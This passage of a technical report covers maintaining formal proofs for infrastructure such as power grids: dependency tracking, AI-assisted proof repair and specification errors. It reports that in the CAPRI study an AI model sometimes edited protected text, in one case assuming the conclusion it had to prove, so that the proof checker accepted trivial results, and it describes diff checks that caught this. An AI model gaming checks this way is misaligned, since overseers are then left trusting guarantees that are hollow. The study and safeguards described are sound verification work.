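Che and colleagues tested the method on 229 real edits to Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. They assumed that somebody had reviewed every theorem in the files before the edits, which gave 12,898 reviews, and compared ProofPatch with simpler methods:

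| How the software chooses reviews to repeat | Sent back | Sent back needlessly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement's own text changed | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| Its text, or that of anything it names, changed | 308 | 237 | 47 |
| As above, plus nearby commands that affect meaning | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| Anything in the file changed | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| ProofPatch | 118 | 0 | 0 |

ProofPatch's perfect score is not very informative, because the researchers defined a necessary review by the same test that ProofPatch applies. The more useful results are that fewer than 1 per cent of the reviews needed repeating and that comparing text missed many of these. Even ProofPatch selected 27 reviews because of a single edit to a definition, although 26 theorems stated the same facts after the edit as before.

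Choosing what to count as a change was difficult too. An early version of ProofPatch treated a file's whole list of imports as a dependency, so two edits that only removed an import sent back 88 reviews unnecessarily. A grid operator would have the same problem if every proof depended on a file called "network model", because each weekly update would invalidate all of them.

This problem is worse in electricity grids, because the voltage at any point depends at least slightly on the impedance of every line in the connected network. Suppose a grid has 200 districts with 50 proofs each, and each proof takes 30 seconds to recheck. If all the proofs use one model of the whole grid, replacing a single cable means rechecking all 10,000, which takes about 83 hours on one processor. If each district instead has a contract with its neighbours, and the new cable doesn't violate that contract, only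 that district's 50 proofs need rechecking, which takes 25 minutes. Dependency tracking therefore saves much more work on a grid that engineers have already divided with contracts.

### What it takes to fix a broken proof

Rechecking a proof takes little effort if the proof still works, but somebody has to repair it if it doesn't. The best-known verified system is seL4, a small operating-system core, which Ammann says withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. She adds that the effort such proofs take has historically scaled poorly with a system's size.

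Proofs often break even when a change makes no difference to behaviour. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) rearranged the code of small verified programs, for example by moving part of it into a separate function. They used Lean to confirm that each new program always gave the same answer as the old one. When the rearrangement changed the program's structure, the benchmark's original proofs still worked for an average of only 4.3 per cent of the new versions. For proofs by three specialised AI models, the averages ranged from 13.3 to 26.8 per cent.

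Most of the repairs were small. Changing a single name fixed 51 of the 54 failures of supplied proofs where the researchers could try such an edit, and 58 of 85 failures of AI-written proofs. The programs were mostly very short, and those that came with a proof had a median length of one line.

A proof that the old and new programs are equivalent can also replace the repair. Mandiga and Li deliberately excluded this proof from their test, but an operator could use it to transfer the old guarantee to the new program. If a new grid solver always gives the same answers as the old one, anything proved about the old answers also holds for the new ones.

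Repair takes more thought when a change makes one of the proof's assumptions false. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes such a case in a garbage collector, a program that frees memory other software no longer needs. The collector sorts data by age and usually clears the young items without searching the old ones. The original proof assumed that old items never pointed to younger ones. Then the developers allowed programs to update old items, which made that assumption false. The collector could have discarded a young item that an old one still pointed to.

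The developers had the program keep a list of these pointers, and they needed a proof that the collector would follow every pointer on it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed replacing the condition "no such pointers exist" with "every such pointer is on the list". Wang judged the new condition to be right, and Codex helped repair the proof.

After the proof assistant had accepted the main theorem, an audit found that the specification connecting the theorem to the program still contained the old assumption. The guarantee would have excluded the behaviour the developers had just added. An equivalent error on a grid would be a proof that still assumes only one line connects two areas after a second has been added.

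### AI systems that repair proofs

Wang's report covers one project with close human supervision. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *CAPRI*, using Isabelle, another proof assistant. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to repair twelve broken proofs from four projects. Six had failed during real development, and the researchers created the other six by deleting working proofs.

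They ran the model three times on each proof under each of five sets of rules, and 138 of the 180 runs produced a valid repair. With one attempt and no error message, the model succeeded in 22 of 36 runs. With up to four attempts and Isabelle's error messages, it succeeded in 31 of 36. Those 31 included all 18 runs on deleted proofs but only 13 of the 18 on real failures. There was one real failure that the model did not repair in any of 15 runs.

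The size of the surrounding project also seems to matter. In the ProofPatch experiments, Che and colleagues removed proofs and asked the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B to supply new ones. With up to three rounds of feedback, it succeeded on 37 of 41 tasks in small examples, but on only 7 of 31 in Mathlib files of 100 to 400 lines. These experiments test whether a model can fill a gap in existing work. Such gaps are easier to set up than real changes, but may differ from them in difficulty.

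Results on seL4 itself have been less encouraging. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that two reasoning models failed to prove a representative seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of error messages. Newer models may do better, and one theorem is a very small sample.

Some systems update a program and its proof together. The one in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) finds faults in a compiler (a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run) and updates the correctness proofs along with the code. But there is little evidence about maintaining whole projects. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 multi-module projects, tests whether AI agents can write programs and proofs together. It leaves the repeated small changes of ordinary maintenance to future work.

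An AI that usually succeeds on a single proof could still leave a grid without a complete guarantee. Suppose a change breaks 20 proofs and the AI repairs each with probability 31/36, the rate in the better CAPRI test. If successes are independent, the chance of repairing all 20 is about 5 per cent. The gatekeeper therefore needs a way to keep the AI out of districts with missing proofs while letting it work elsewhere. A missing proof is inconvenient but safe, provided the gatekeeper treats it as a refusal.

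Woodcock and colleagues also found a more worrying failure. Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 of the 180 runs, but in six of these the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. In one case it added the conclusion as an assumption, which made the theorem trivial to prove. In the other five it deleted protected text around the proof. Isabelle correctly accepted all six files, because each contained valid proofs of whatever statements remained in it.

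A separate program caught these cases by comparing each file with the original. When the researchers let the model submit only the body of the proof, it made no forbidden changes and still succeeded in 29 of 36 runs. The small drop in successful runs seems worth accepting for a gatekeeper, because an AI that can edit both the proof and the specification could satisfy any requirement by weakening it.

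### Why cheaper proofs shift the work to specifications

Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce (see the first section). A proof assistant can reject bad proofs, but it can't check whether the specifications and assumptions are right. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, and lists as an open problem how to handle specifications when systems change.

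Human experts missed an error in one of Lahiri's examples, a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element in the answer to appear in both lists. The experts rated it as strong, but an empty answer always satisfies it. A grid specification that required every overload on the gatekeeper's list to be real would have the same gap, because a gatekeeper that listed no overloads would pass.

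AI can write formal statements quickly, but it often gets their meaning wrong. Che and colleagues cite a test in which an agent using GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean could process 87.2 per cent of the translations, but only 57.7 per cent of the 227 meant the same as the original, so about a third of those Lean could process were wrong.

Automatic tests of meaning can miss most wrong statements. Che and colleagues' tool searches for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and unnecessary conditions. On 1,527 statements that people had already judged, its warnings were right 88 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on which of these findings counted, but it found only 5 to 8 per cent of the wrong statements. Most of those it missed were true and consistent but described something different from what the writer meant.

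Assumptions need the same attention. While auditing his own tool, Lwin found that a file of supporting proofs could introduce a false assumption unnoticed, and anything can be proved from a false assumption. Lean correctly checked that the result followed from the assumption, but the tool reported the result as unconditional. He changed the tool to reject such files. A gatekeeper should compare the exact statement that the proof assistant accepted, including every assumption, with the one that people approved.

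Human review could then limit how quickly updates are made. Suppose a gatekeeper relies on 10,000 formal statements, and 100 of them need to be reviewed again each week. At 20 minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work, close to one engineer's working week, even if AI repairs every proof without human help. Reviewing all 10,000 after each weekly update would take about 100 engineers. Choosing what to recheck therefore matters even more for people's workload than for computing time.

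### Connections that no dependency record contains

Dependency tracking records the facts that a proof used, but a change often adds a connection that didn't exist when the proof was written. This weakness matters particularly for infrastructure.

The two pumping stations in the earlier city example show how this happens. The grid operator moved both to the same substation. If the proof for each station records only that it has a working power supply, neither recorded fact has changed. But the proof that at least one station would keep running if any substation failed no longer holds.

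Proofs about infrastructure often rely on something being absent, such as a second line between North and South or a shared substation. Adding a fact can therefore undermine an old proof, whereas in pure mathematics proving a new theorem leaves the old ones true. A system like ARIA's would have to record each absence explicitly, for instance by stating that a list of the lines between two areas is complete. Building another line would then change the list and trigger the right checks, though this works only for absences that somebody thought to record.

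Periodic full re-verification can catch many of the rest. The software ignores the dependency record and rechecks every proof against the current model. If the model includes the move, the run will find the false proof even if the dependency record didn't connect the move to that proof. With 100 processors, rechecking the 10,000 proofs in the earlier example would take about 50 minutes, so the operator could do it every night. An unrecorded dependency would then affect the guarantee for about a day at most after the change enters the model, assuming the gatekeeper stops relying on a proof as soon as it fails.

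A full verification run won't help if the move was never recorded in the model. A runtime monitor might detect nothing until the shared substation failed, since both stations would work normally until then. Only an inspection or a report from the grid operator would reveal the problem earlier.

Full runs are also the best way to measure how reliable the dependency record is. When a full run finds a broken proof that the incremental check had passed, engineers should add the missing dependency and look for similar gaps elsewhere. Finding no such proofs in a year of weekly runs would be encouraging but not conclusive, because missing dependencies could still cause the incremental check to miss a broken proof in up to about one week in 18, at 95 per cent confidence.
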